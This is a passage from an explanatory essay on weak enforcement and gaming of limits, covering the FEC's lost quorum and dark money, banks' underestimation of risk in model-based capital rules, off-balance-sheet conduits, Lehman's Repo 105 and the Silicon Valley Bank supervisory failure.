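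In 2001 the Court accepted two justifications for the limits, including that large donors might gain undue influence over an officeholder's judgment, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The 2026 majority replied that the Court had since rejected undue influence as a reason to limit political speech.

The other justification was preventing circumvention, in which donors use a party to get around the limit on gifts to a candidate. The majority held that the earmarking and disclosure rules already deal with this risk.

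The free-speech argument against these rules doesn't depend on how well anyone enforces them. A limit on what a party may spend with its candidate also limits how many voters it can reach, and an official who enforces that limit is policing political messages. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican chair of the FEC, told NOTUS that he rejects the "biased premise" that more regulation of political speech is a good thing. Someone who shares this view would not call the end of the spending limits a failure.

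The argument about circumvention depends on enforcement, because someone has to investigate suspected earmarking. When the Court ruled, the FEC had been unable to open an investigation for 14 months. Disclosure is a more reliable safeguard here, because parties must name their donors. But voters can't tell from a disclosed gift to a party what the donor asked for.

Court rulings can also weaken limits that no court has struck down. Before the November 2026 election, Washington State's campaign finance regulator suspended enforcement of a $75,000 limit on what candidates for statewide and legislative office may give their own campaigns in the last weeks of a race. The law firm Nossaman's newsletter, *Compliance Notes* (2026), reported that the commissioners doubted the limit would survive a constitutional challenge. The limit is still law, but candidates can now exceed it openly.

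### Donors whom nobody names

Citizens United removed a limit on spending, but the justices agreed eight to one that the government may require political spenders to name their donors, as Petry (2026) noted in *Money in Politics Roundup*. Super PACs must therefore list their contributors. But a contributor may be a nonprofit or a shell company that doesn't have to disclose where its own money came from. Spending by such groups is known as dark money.

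Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, estimated dark money in the 2024 federal elections for the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for fuller disclosure. The total, which combines four channels, exceeded the previous record of $1 billion, set in 2020.

| Channel | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to super PACs | $1.3 billion | The super PACs' reports to the FEC |
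| Online ads | $315 million | Records that some platforms choose to publish |
| Television ads | $242 million | The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising |
| Spending that the groups reported to the FEC themselves | $43 million | The groups' own reports |

When a group appeared in more than one set of records, Massoglia counted only the larger of its ad spending and the spending it reported to the FEC. The total leaves out payments to social media influencers, some ads on streaming services, unreported radio ads, and most billboards and flyers. It also depends on each platform's definition of a political ad. Massoglia therefore calls it an underestimate, perhaps a large one. There may be a small error in the other direction, because an ad that attacks a senator without asking for a vote may be meant to influence a bill rather than an election.

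Most of this secrecy is legal. A television ad that avoids phrases such as "vote for" generally goes unreported unless it runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. An online ad that avoids such phrases goes unreported no matter when it runs.

In 2024, Majority Forward, a nonprofit tied to the Democratic leaders in the Senate, put more than $136 million into Senate races, including $81.7 million that it gave to Senate Majority PAC, a super PAC. Senate Majority PAC funded a new super PAC called WinSenate, which bought the ads. Using public donor records, voters could trace the money from WinSenate back through Senate Majority PAC to Majority Forward, but not to Majority Forward's own donors.

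Donors can also delay disclosure until after an election. In the final weeks of a 2026 House primary in Kentucky, a new group called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million in support of Representative Thomas Massie. Petry found that the group didn't have to report its donors until after the vote, so even a complete and accurate report would come too late to inform voters in that primary.

Better enforcement could reduce some of the secrecy around donors. A nonprofit whose major purpose is to influence federal elections has to register as a political committee and name its donors. A person who gives through a shell company to hide their identity may be breaking the ban on contributions in another's name. But four commissioners have to agree before the FEC can act on either, and they split on these kinds of cases.

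Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the splits. Dark money groups spent about $1.2 billion to help Democrats in 2024 and about $664 million to help Republicans, so Republican commissioners who read the disclosure rules narrowly have recently shielded more spending for Democrats than for Republicans. Cooksey's objection to regulating speech fits this pattern better than favoritism does, although commissioners may still favor their own party in particular cases.

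The commission can also loosen a rule. Courts allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs on the understanding that these groups would act independently of candidates. In 2024 the FEC allowed candidates to raise money jointly with super PACs, and recent rulings let the two work together on canvassing. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, John Cornyn and Ken Paxton each set up a joint fundraising committee that listed a supportive super PAC as a recipient. Detecting violations becomes less useful as the commission permits more of this cooperation.

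Disclosure alone may not stop donors from exchanging money for favors either. On April 30, 2026, a subsidiary of the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. That is about 1,400 times what a person could give a candidate for one election. Within two weeks, Trump had met Reynolds representatives and the Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance that opened the way for flavored e-cigarettes. The timing does not prove an exchange, but the gift was public and within the contribution rules, so the FEC had no excess contribution to detect.

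### The commission without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, after the Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson resigned. Its staff still publish campaign reports, accept complaints, and advise on whether the commissioners should find reason to believe that someone broke the law, as the chair, Shana Broussard (2026), explained in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*. They can also continue investigations that the commissioners approved before the quorum lapsed, according to the FEC's *FY 2026 Mgmt Challenges*.

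The agency could therefore still monitor campaign money but could no longer decide cases. Eight days before the midterm elections, after an attempted hack, its electronic filing system went down for two days, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* (2026), citing The New York Times. The outage also weakened its monitoring by delaying the rapid reports that groups must file on late spending, while super PACs were spending record sums.

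The 180 cases the commission closed in the 12 months before the lapse resulted in about $1 million in civil penalties, according to CBS News, or roughly $5,600 per case. The average among cases with a penalty was higher, because some of the 180 ended without one. A table from the FEC (2026) gives a higher total of $1,654,288 for fiscal year 2025, but that figure covers a different 12 months and includes administrative fines and settlements reached through mediation. The same table shows no closed cases and no penalties for the last three months of 2025.

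Penalties had already fallen every year before the lapse since fiscal year 2022, when the commission assessed about $3.6 million.

The agency's backlog fell slightly from 161 pending cases in April 2025 to 154 about six months later, then rose to at least 195 in early March 2026 and 307 by October. Most of the increase came as the midterm campaigns got under way, when candidates tend to file complaints against each other anyway.

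By December 2026, 95 cases were approaching the five-year limit. The pending cases include a complaint that Karoline Leavitt, later Trump's press secretary, accepted excessive donations when she ran for the House in 2022. She denies wrongdoing. The five-year limit for any violation from that campaign will expire during 2027. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the commission would probably dismiss dozens of cases. When the commission returned to full strength after its 2020 lapse, it had nearly 500 delayed cases, some of which expired without a ruling, according to NOTUS's *Trump Has Kneecapped the FEC and Won’t Fix It*.

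The Senate Rules Committee held a hearing on Trump's two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on November 17, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*. Republicans had lost their Senate majority two weeks earlier. The committee approved the nominees along party lines on December 1, leaving the full Senate about a month to confirm them before Democrats took control. The ten former commissioners had warned in their letter that Democrats might block the nominations "indefinitely". Three of the signers, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trey Trainor, had resigned from the commission since January 2025.

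Confirmation would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats, and every decision would have to be unanimous. Two Democrats who wanted an investigation would need to persuade both Republicans, whereas in a full commission three Democrats need to persuade only one of three Republicans. Even at its earlier pace of 180 cases a year, the commission would need about 20 months to clear 307 cases, assuming nobody filed a new complaint. It would also have fewer experienced staff. According to the agency's financial report, which Greenwood cited, it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in fiscal year 2026.

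The lapse also qualifies the claim that the four-vote rule keeps enforcement fair. The rule did stop the two remaining Democrats from using the agency against Republicans. But a president can stop the agency from punishing anyone by removing commissioners or leaving seats empty, and a Senate majority can do the same by delaying nominees. The ten former commissioners said the structure protects against partisan administration "only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum".

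### Whether the lapse led to more violations

Former FEC officials disagree about whether the commission's dysfunction encourages violations. Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat whom Trump removed, told NOTUS that it "makes following the law optional" and emboldens the people most inclined to break it. Brad Smith, a former Republican chair who now leads the Institute for Free Speech, said that no decent lawyer would tell a client to break the law because the commission lacks a quorum. Both may be right, since the people Weintraub describes may not ask a lawyer.

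The law partly supports Smith. A future commission would have until October 2031 to seek a penalty for a violation committed in October 2026. The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and willful violations without waiting for the FEC. The expected penalty therefore fell during the lapse, but not to zero.

Weintraub and Smith were giving impressions, as was Noti when he spoke of more boundary-pushing, and none of them offered a count. Some of what they noticed may come from confusion about the rules. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the FEC in April 2026 whether she could spend campaign funds on childcare while she voted, and an official replied that the commission could not issue an opinion. A candidate who goes ahead after such an answer may have done nothing wrong.

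A better test would use the FEC's published reports to find every gift above the limit that a committee failed to refund or lawfully reassign within 60 days, and compare the rate of such gifts in the 2026 elections with the rates in 2022 and 2024. An increase would suggest that the threat of a penalty had been limiting excess gifts. Complaints would be less useful, because federal law keeps them confidential until the commission closes the case. Party spending would also be a poor measure, because the Supreme Court made much more of it legal halfway through 2026.

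This test would miss straw donors and secret cooperation with super PACs, which people who want to break the rules are more likely to use. It would also measure only the effect of losing a weak penalty, which averaged $5,600 per case. If excess gifts were no more common during the lapse, donors may have been obeying for other reasons, or the penalty may never have deterred many of them.

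## Bank capital limits calculated with the banks' own models

Bank supervisors try to limit risk. A committee can add up the dollars covered by the contribution limit, but nobody can observe the risk of a loan directly. Since 2007 many of the largest banks have estimated it themselves, using models that supervisors approve, and those estimates determine how much the banks may lend.

Supervisors limit the risks banks take because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks. A bank's owners keep the profits from risky lending, while taxpayers may bear part of the losses. A capital requirement makes the owners risk more of their own money.

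### How a risk weight changes the limit

A bank's equity is the money that its owners have invested or left in the bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To find its capital ratio, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results, and divides its equity by the total:

capital ratio = equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank's ratio of equity to risk-weighted assets must not fall below a minimum, which the examples here take to be 8 percent. A bank with $8 billion of equity can hold up to $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its loans have a risk weight of 100 percent, it can lend $100 billion. If they have a weight of 50 percent, it can lend $200 billion. Losses of 4 percent on its loans would wipe out half of its equity in the first case and all of it in the second.

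The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own laws, introduced risk weights in its first agreement, Basel I, in 1988. The agreement sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights between 0 and 100 percent. A loan to a struggling manufacturer needed the same capital as a loan to a solid one but paid more interest, so banks had a reason to pick the riskier borrower within each group.

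Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks choose between fixed risk weights and their own models. A bank that used its own model estimated each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to pay within the next year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. With standard values for the formula's other inputs, a probability of 0.38 percent gave a weight of about 65 percent, and 0.54 percent gave about 76 percent.

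Regulators expected these weights to be more accurate because they depended on the individual borrower, whom the bank knew better than officials did. Before supervisors would approve a model, the bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. It also had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Regulators set the formula so that requirements would be slightly lower on average than with fixed weights, to compensate banks for the cost of building the models.

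### German loan records

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates with what later happened to the loans, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that adopted models had made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over as long as five years, so during that period a bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for the model-based loans affected its capital requirement. A firm could have a model-based loan from one of these banks and a fixed-weight loan from another, with both banks estimating its probability of default.

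Between 2008 and 2012, the banks estimated that on average 1.8 percent of their model-based loans would default within a year, but 2.6 percent did. For loans with fixed weights, they estimated 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted. Among loans to the same firm in the same year, the estimated default rate was 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital requirement.

Under the formula, the capital requirement falls most steeply at the lowest default probabilities, so banks gain most from underestimating the risk of fairly safe borrowers. The underestimates followed that pattern.

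| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual default rate relative to the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from the estimate | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

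By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The sample begins in a recession, when defaults run high, but the banks' default estimates for model-based loans were also too low in each year of the recovery.

Banks with less capital gave the same firm a lower probability of default than better-capitalized banks did in the same year. So did banks that earned more of their income from lending. But among the banks with models, the larger ones underestimated the probability of default less.

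Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Supervisors might have noticed such a cut. But for model-based loans made in the year after the reform, the underestimate in 2009 was about 0.8 percentage points larger than for those made the year before. Loans with fixed weights showed no such difference.

The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept fixed risk weights. They increased it most to firms with low estimated probabilities of default, as regulators had intended, but those were the firms whose risk they understated most. The reform was meant to make banking safer, but it also helped the largest banks grow, because smaller banks could not afford the models.

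### Why supervisors missed the gap

Supervisors had approved every model, but a wrong default estimate is hard to spot. In the safest group of borrowers, the average estimate was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent. For a bank with 100 such borrowers, that is the difference between one default about every 17 years and one about every two years. Even at the actual rate, a supervisor would see no defaults in about 59 percent of years.

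Behn and his coauthors could see the pattern because they pooled 45 banks over five years. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time and had no data on interest rates. Those rates averaged 8.8 percent on model-based loans and 7.9 percent on the others, so banks were charging more for loans that they reported as safer.

The understatement was smaller for firms that also had a credit rating from an outside agency, much as Danish taxpayers hid little of the income that their employers had reported. A bank that gave such a firm an unusually low probability of default would have contradicted a rating that supervisors could look up. But only 0.1 percent of the firms had a rating, so this evidence is only suggestive.

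In another outside check, the European Central Bank reviewed the loans of 25 German banks in 2013. The banks then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans, and the additions tended to be larger at banks with a higher share of model-based loans.

### Trading losses

Supervisors can check estimates of trading risk much sooner, because a bank learns every day whether it has lost more than it predicted. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), large US banks held trading portfolios of about $2 trillion in 2017, or 10 percent of total assets, up from 2.5 percent in the early 1990s.

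A bank reports its value-at-risk, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers these figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank with an accurate model would have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

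Banks also had more exceptions when they needed capital more. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much equity typically varied), the bank had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter. Riskier trading alone would not explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value-at-risk.

The authorities punish exceptions by raising a bank's capital requirement. The bank must hold capital equal to its value-at-risk, scaled up to a ten-day period, times a multiplier. According to Begley and colleagues, the multiplier is 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year, 3.4 for a bank with five, and 4 for a bank with ten or more.

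This penalty can be too small even when detection is nearly certain. Suppose a bank's true ten-day value-at-risk is $1 billion, so it should hold three times that, or $3 billion, in capital, but it reports $700 million and holds $2.1 billion. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about 13 exceptions over the next year and face the maximum multiplier of 4. It must then hold $2.8 billion, which is still $200 million less than if it had reported accurately. Supervisors also scrutinize banks with many exceptions more closely, which may deter underreporting more than the multiplier does.

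The multiplier rises most at the fifth exception, so a bank with four has more to lose from another than a bank that already has five. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

Banks can lower the risk they report without falsifying any data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk differed systematically with a bank's simulation method, its holding period and the amount of past data it used. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

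### Honest mistakes

Models can also be wrong by accident. Markets were unusually volatile after President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, and US banks had more exceptions that quarter than at any time since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions more in capital, though the exceptions may have come from the market rather than an attempt to understate risk.

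Researchers try to separate honest mistakes from strategic ones by checking whether the mistakes vary with what a bank stands to gain. Honest mistakes should be about as common on loans where the estimate affects capital as on loans where it doesn't, and no more common when a bank runs short of equity. In both the German data and the trading data, the mistakes do vary with what the bank stands to gain.

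A bank that was badly prepared for the 2008 crisis could have both lost equity and had a poor model without intending to mislead. Begley and colleagues answered this objection with the comparison at the fifth exception, since a bank with five exceptions is unlikely to have a much worse model than a bank with four. Exceptions cluster in turbulent periods, so some gap might appear even among honest banks, but a fivefold gap is hard to explain by clustering.

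The German results have a more innocent explanation, the winner's curse. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate can offer the best terms, so banks tend to win the loans whose risk they have underestimated. Behn and colleagues concede that this may have happened, but they doubt that it explains everything, because the higher interest rates suggest that banks knew about the risk. The interest rate evidence is weaker than the rest, since they had to infer the rates from repayment records and could do so for only about 4 percent of the loan records.

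They also considered whether banks had been unable to update their approved models. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves reported lower risk weights and had higher losses.

The three economists do not accuse the banks of fraud. Whether a bank understates its risk deliberately or out of honest optimism, it holds less capital than regulators intended. The motive matters for the remedy, because a larger fine might deter deliberate understatement but would not correct honest optimism.

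### Floors and leverage ratios

Supervisors could supply the models instead. Behn and his coauthors doubt that this remedy would work, because banks would then shift toward loans whose risk the official model underestimated. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

In 2017 the Basel Committee instead limited how much a bank could gain from its estimates. It raised the minimum probability of default banks may use and introduced an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the fixed weights would give. If the bank with $200 billion of loans uses a model that gives an average weight of 50 percent where the fixed weight is 100 percent, the floor raises its risk-weighted assets from $100 billion to $145 billion, and the equity it needs from $8 billion to $11.6 billion.

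Another safeguard is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's equity with its total assets and ignores risk weights. The Basel minimum is 3 percent, so the same bank would need at least $6 billion of equity whatever its models produced. The leverage ratio would become the tighter limit only if the average risk weight fell below 37.5 percent, since 8 percent of 37.5 percent is 3 percent. A bank can't lower its total assets by being optimistic about its borrowers, but before 2008 banks moved assets into off-balance-sheet vehicles.

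These simpler limits bring back the problem of capital requirements that don't reflect risk, which the models were meant to solve. A leverage ratio requires the same equity for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so a bank constrained by the ratio has a reason to hold the riskier asset. Likewise, once the output floor applies, a bank doesn't lower its capital requirement by choosing a borrower that its model rates as safer.

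The German data also contain evidence in favor of models. Approved models were better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't. Lending also grew most to firms with low estimated risk, and the three economists leave open whether the benefits of that lending outweighed the loss of safety. A floor set low enough to apply only occasionally would preserve some of these benefits, but it would let banks understate risk as long as their capital requirements stayed above the floor.

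### The US proposal of March 2026

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators proposed capital rules in March 2026 to replace a 2023 draft, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The rules would end the use of banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. They would also reduce the capital that the largest banks must hold by about 5 percent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), whereas the 2023 draft would have raised it by up to 20 percent. A 2024 revision of that draft would have raised a core requirement for the largest banks by 9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

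Removing the models would make it harder for banks to understate their risk. But the lower requirement would let them take more risk with the same equity, and better measurement cannot offset a limit that regulators set too loosely. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the changes would make requirements reflect risk better. Banks had lobbied hard against the 2023 draft.

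Banks still object to parts of the new proposal. They currently hold no capital against credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. The proposal would count 10 percent of those unused lines when setting capital requirements. Banks warn that they might have to cut back on card lending, and regulators reply that nobody can be sure a bank would cancel the lines in a crisis.

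The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. On December 1, Bowman said she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The proposal set no date by which banks would have to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, May 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that the group accuses her of meeting secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the rules. If the accusation is true, the banks have captured the people who write the limit, and no check on the banks' risk estimates would reveal it. The Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge in November to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules were still pending.

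## Bank supervisors and risks that moved outside the rules

A bank can also take more risk than its supervisors intended, without understating anything, by moving loans to where the capital rule does not count them and promising to cover the losses. Before 2008, large American and European banks did this with hundreds of billions of dollars of assets, and their regulators knew how it worked.

### Conduits and their guarantees

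A conduit was a company that a bank set up solely to buy and hold financial assets, such as mortgage-backed securities. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, mainly to money market funds seeking a safe place for cash. The assets usually matured in three to five years and the paper within 30 days, so the conduit constantly had to sell new paper to pay off the old.

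The funds bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) classified these guarantees using reports from the rating agency Moody's. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay off the paper whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators reasoned that this covered a temporary shortage of buyers rather than bad loans. They required no capital for it until 2004, and a tenth of the normal amount afterward.

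In practice the two guarantees protected investors almost equally well. Most contracts defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments above some threshold, and both happen slowly. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who saw trouble coming could stop buying new paper, and the bank then had to pay them in full before the assets officially defaulted.

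### The same equity behind more loans

The bank in the earlier example has $8 billion of equity and has reached its 8 percent minimum by lending $100 billion at a risk weight of 100 percent. Suppose it sells half of its loans to a conduit and gives the conduit a liquidity guarantee. The guarantee counts as only $5 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the bank can make $45 billion of new loans.

| | At the start | After selling $50 billion of loans | After making new loans |
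|---|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's books | $100 billion | $50 billion | $95 billion |
| Loans in the conduit | 0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | $100 billion | $55 billion | $100 billion |
| Equity | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Capital ratio | 8 percent | 14.5 percent | 8 percent |
| Equity left if 6 percent of all loans go bad and the bank recovers nothing | $2 billion | $2 billion | −$0.7 billion |

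The bank correctly reports an 8 percent ratio at both the start and the end. But by the end it bears the risk of $145 billion of loans, and losses it could have survived at the start would make it insolvent.

At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's Tier 1 capital, the core capital that regulators count. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had $68.6 billion of paper against $31.2 billion of Tier 1 capital. Both banks reported Tier 1 ratios of about 8.5 percent, which looked healthy.

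American banks also used conduits to get around a leverage ratio. A bank could leave a conduit off its balance sheet if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss, which was tiny because the assets had rarely defaulted. Banks therefore sold notes covering that loss, equal to about 0.1 percent of the assets by one estimate, and kept the risk of large losses. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

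### Why banks set up conduits

Banks might have wanted conduits for other reasons, such as financing customers cheaply. The three economists tested this by comparing the two kinds of guarantee. Among commercial banks with more than $50 billion in assets, those with less equity relative to total assets used more conduits with liquidity guarantees. The economists found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which protect investors about as well but save no capital. If banks had wanted conduits only as investments, low equity should have affected their use of both guarantees similarly.

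The timing also fits the explanation that banks used conduits to avoid capital rules. The market for conduits' commercial paper stopped growing in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began reviewing off-balance-sheet companies after the collapse of Enron, which had used similar structures to hide debt. In December 2003 they told banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets, but in July 2004 bank regulators let banks exclude those assets from their risk-weighted totals. Commercial banks' conduits then increased their paper with liquidity guarantees from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The housing boom probably contributed, but mortgage lenders and other sponsors with looser capital rules did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

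Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is what one would expect if banks elsewhere used conduits to avoid capital requirements, though two countries are not much evidence by themselves.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium over the Federal Reserve's target rate that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, their outstanding commercial paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back, and only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimated that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming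 that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value.

More examiners would have done little to prevent banks from moving risk into conduits. Moody's had explained in a 2003 publication that conduits let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital, and regulators wrote the 2004 exemption. An examiner who inspected a conduit in 2006 would have found a lawful arrangement. The officials who decided how much capital a guarantee required were the ones who could have stopped the practice.

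### Lehman's quarter-ends

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, took assets off its balance sheet for a few days at a time. It used repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price. A repo is really a loan, so accountants normally leave the securities on the firm's balance sheet. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash and used an accounting rule to record the loans as sales.

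According to The Economist (2010), Lehman gave up securities for cash just before the end of a quarter and used the cash to pay off other debts, so it appeared to have borrowed less. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again to buy the securities back. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Lehman removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49 billion a quarter later, and $50 billion the quarter after that.

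Suppose a firm has $20 billion of equity and $300 billion of assets, or 15 times its equity. If it removes $50 billion of assets for the last week of the quarter, it reports assets of 12.5 times its equity. If it had to report its daily average over the 92-day quarter instead, the figure would be 14.8.

Lehman used this method because it was under pressure to reduce its debt, not because it had to meet a bank's minimum capital ratio, but the method works against any limit that officials check only on a known date.

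Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, described Lehman's Repo 105 deals in a 2,200-page report in March 2010. Lehman had used them since 2001, and much more heavily from late 2007. HousingWire's *Examiner finds Repo 105 helped disguise Lehman's ailing health* quoted an April 2008 email in which Bart McDade, who soon became chief operating officer, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". Lehman's accounting staff called it an "accounting gimmick", according to Institutional Investor's *Anton Valukas*.

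Valukas wrote that the deals "may not have been inherently improper", and he didn't conclude that they broke accounting rules, but he saw a plausible legal claim that Lehman had used them only to manipulate its balance sheet. According to The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010), he also found that the chief executive, Dick Fuld, and two finance chiefs had been "grossly negligent". Lehman may therefore have followed a rule for each transaction while misleading readers of its accounts.

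Better measurement would probably have helped with Repo 105. Everyone in the industry understood conduits, but few people outside Lehman knew about Repo 105. An examiner with access to Lehman's daily records could have seen the assets leave and return every quarter. Even without an examiner, a requirement to report daily averages would have removed most of the benefit of moving them.

### Silicon Valley Bank's losses

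Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 after building up a publicly visible risk. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Such bonds carry low risk weights because nearly all of them are repaid in full. A bank may also record at cost any bonds that it plans to hold to maturity, and the capital rules let a bank of SVB's size ignore losses on most of its other bonds until it sold them.

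The capital ratio can therefore look strong while the bank is in trouble. A bank might have $8 billion of equity, $60 billion of loans, and $40 billion of ten-year government bonds that pay 1.5 percent and have a risk weight of zero. Its capital ratio is 13.3 percent. If interest rates rise to 4.5 percent, the bonds lose about 24 percent of their market value, or $9.5 billion. That is more than the bank's equity, but the reported ratio stays at 13.3 percent.

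The bank can still recover its money by waiting ten years, as long as its depositors wait too. SVB's depositors did not wait. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors.

Supervisors had noticed some of this. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, compared with about 10 at other banks. A supervisory finding is a confidential order to fix a problem.

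| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Federal Reserve supervisors note risks in SVB's liquidity, capital, management and asset quality every year |
| March 2022 | By this date, supervisors know or should know about the bank's main vulnerabilities, according to a 2026 review |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding and tell the bank that they plan to lower its rating for interest rate risk |
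| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities and tries to raise capital |
| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion, and the bank expects to lose over $100 billion more |
| March 10, 2023 | Regulators close the bank before the lower rating has taken effect |

Supervisors had about a year before the two-day run to act on problems they knew about or should have known about.

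### Two reviews of the failure

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the first review, published seven weeks after SVB failed. In the letter released with it (Federal Reserve, 2023), he blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" and wrote that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. He also blamed the Fed's earlier decision to loosen its rules for banks of SVB's size. According to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*, his review concluded that the change had impeded supervision by "promoting a less assertive supervisory approach". But he conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank.

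His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned the second review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its preliminary findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reported that Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion". Some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain they were right, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. According to Bowman, Starling found that neither the looser rules nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had introduced them, caused the delays. Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the bank's weaknesses became most apparent.

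Critics doubt the independence of the second review. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, lawmakers complained to Bowman that Starling had close ties to Quarles and that Bowman herself had voted for the rules. Several former Fed employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the preliminary version as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. But the Fed says its own staff carried out the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope.

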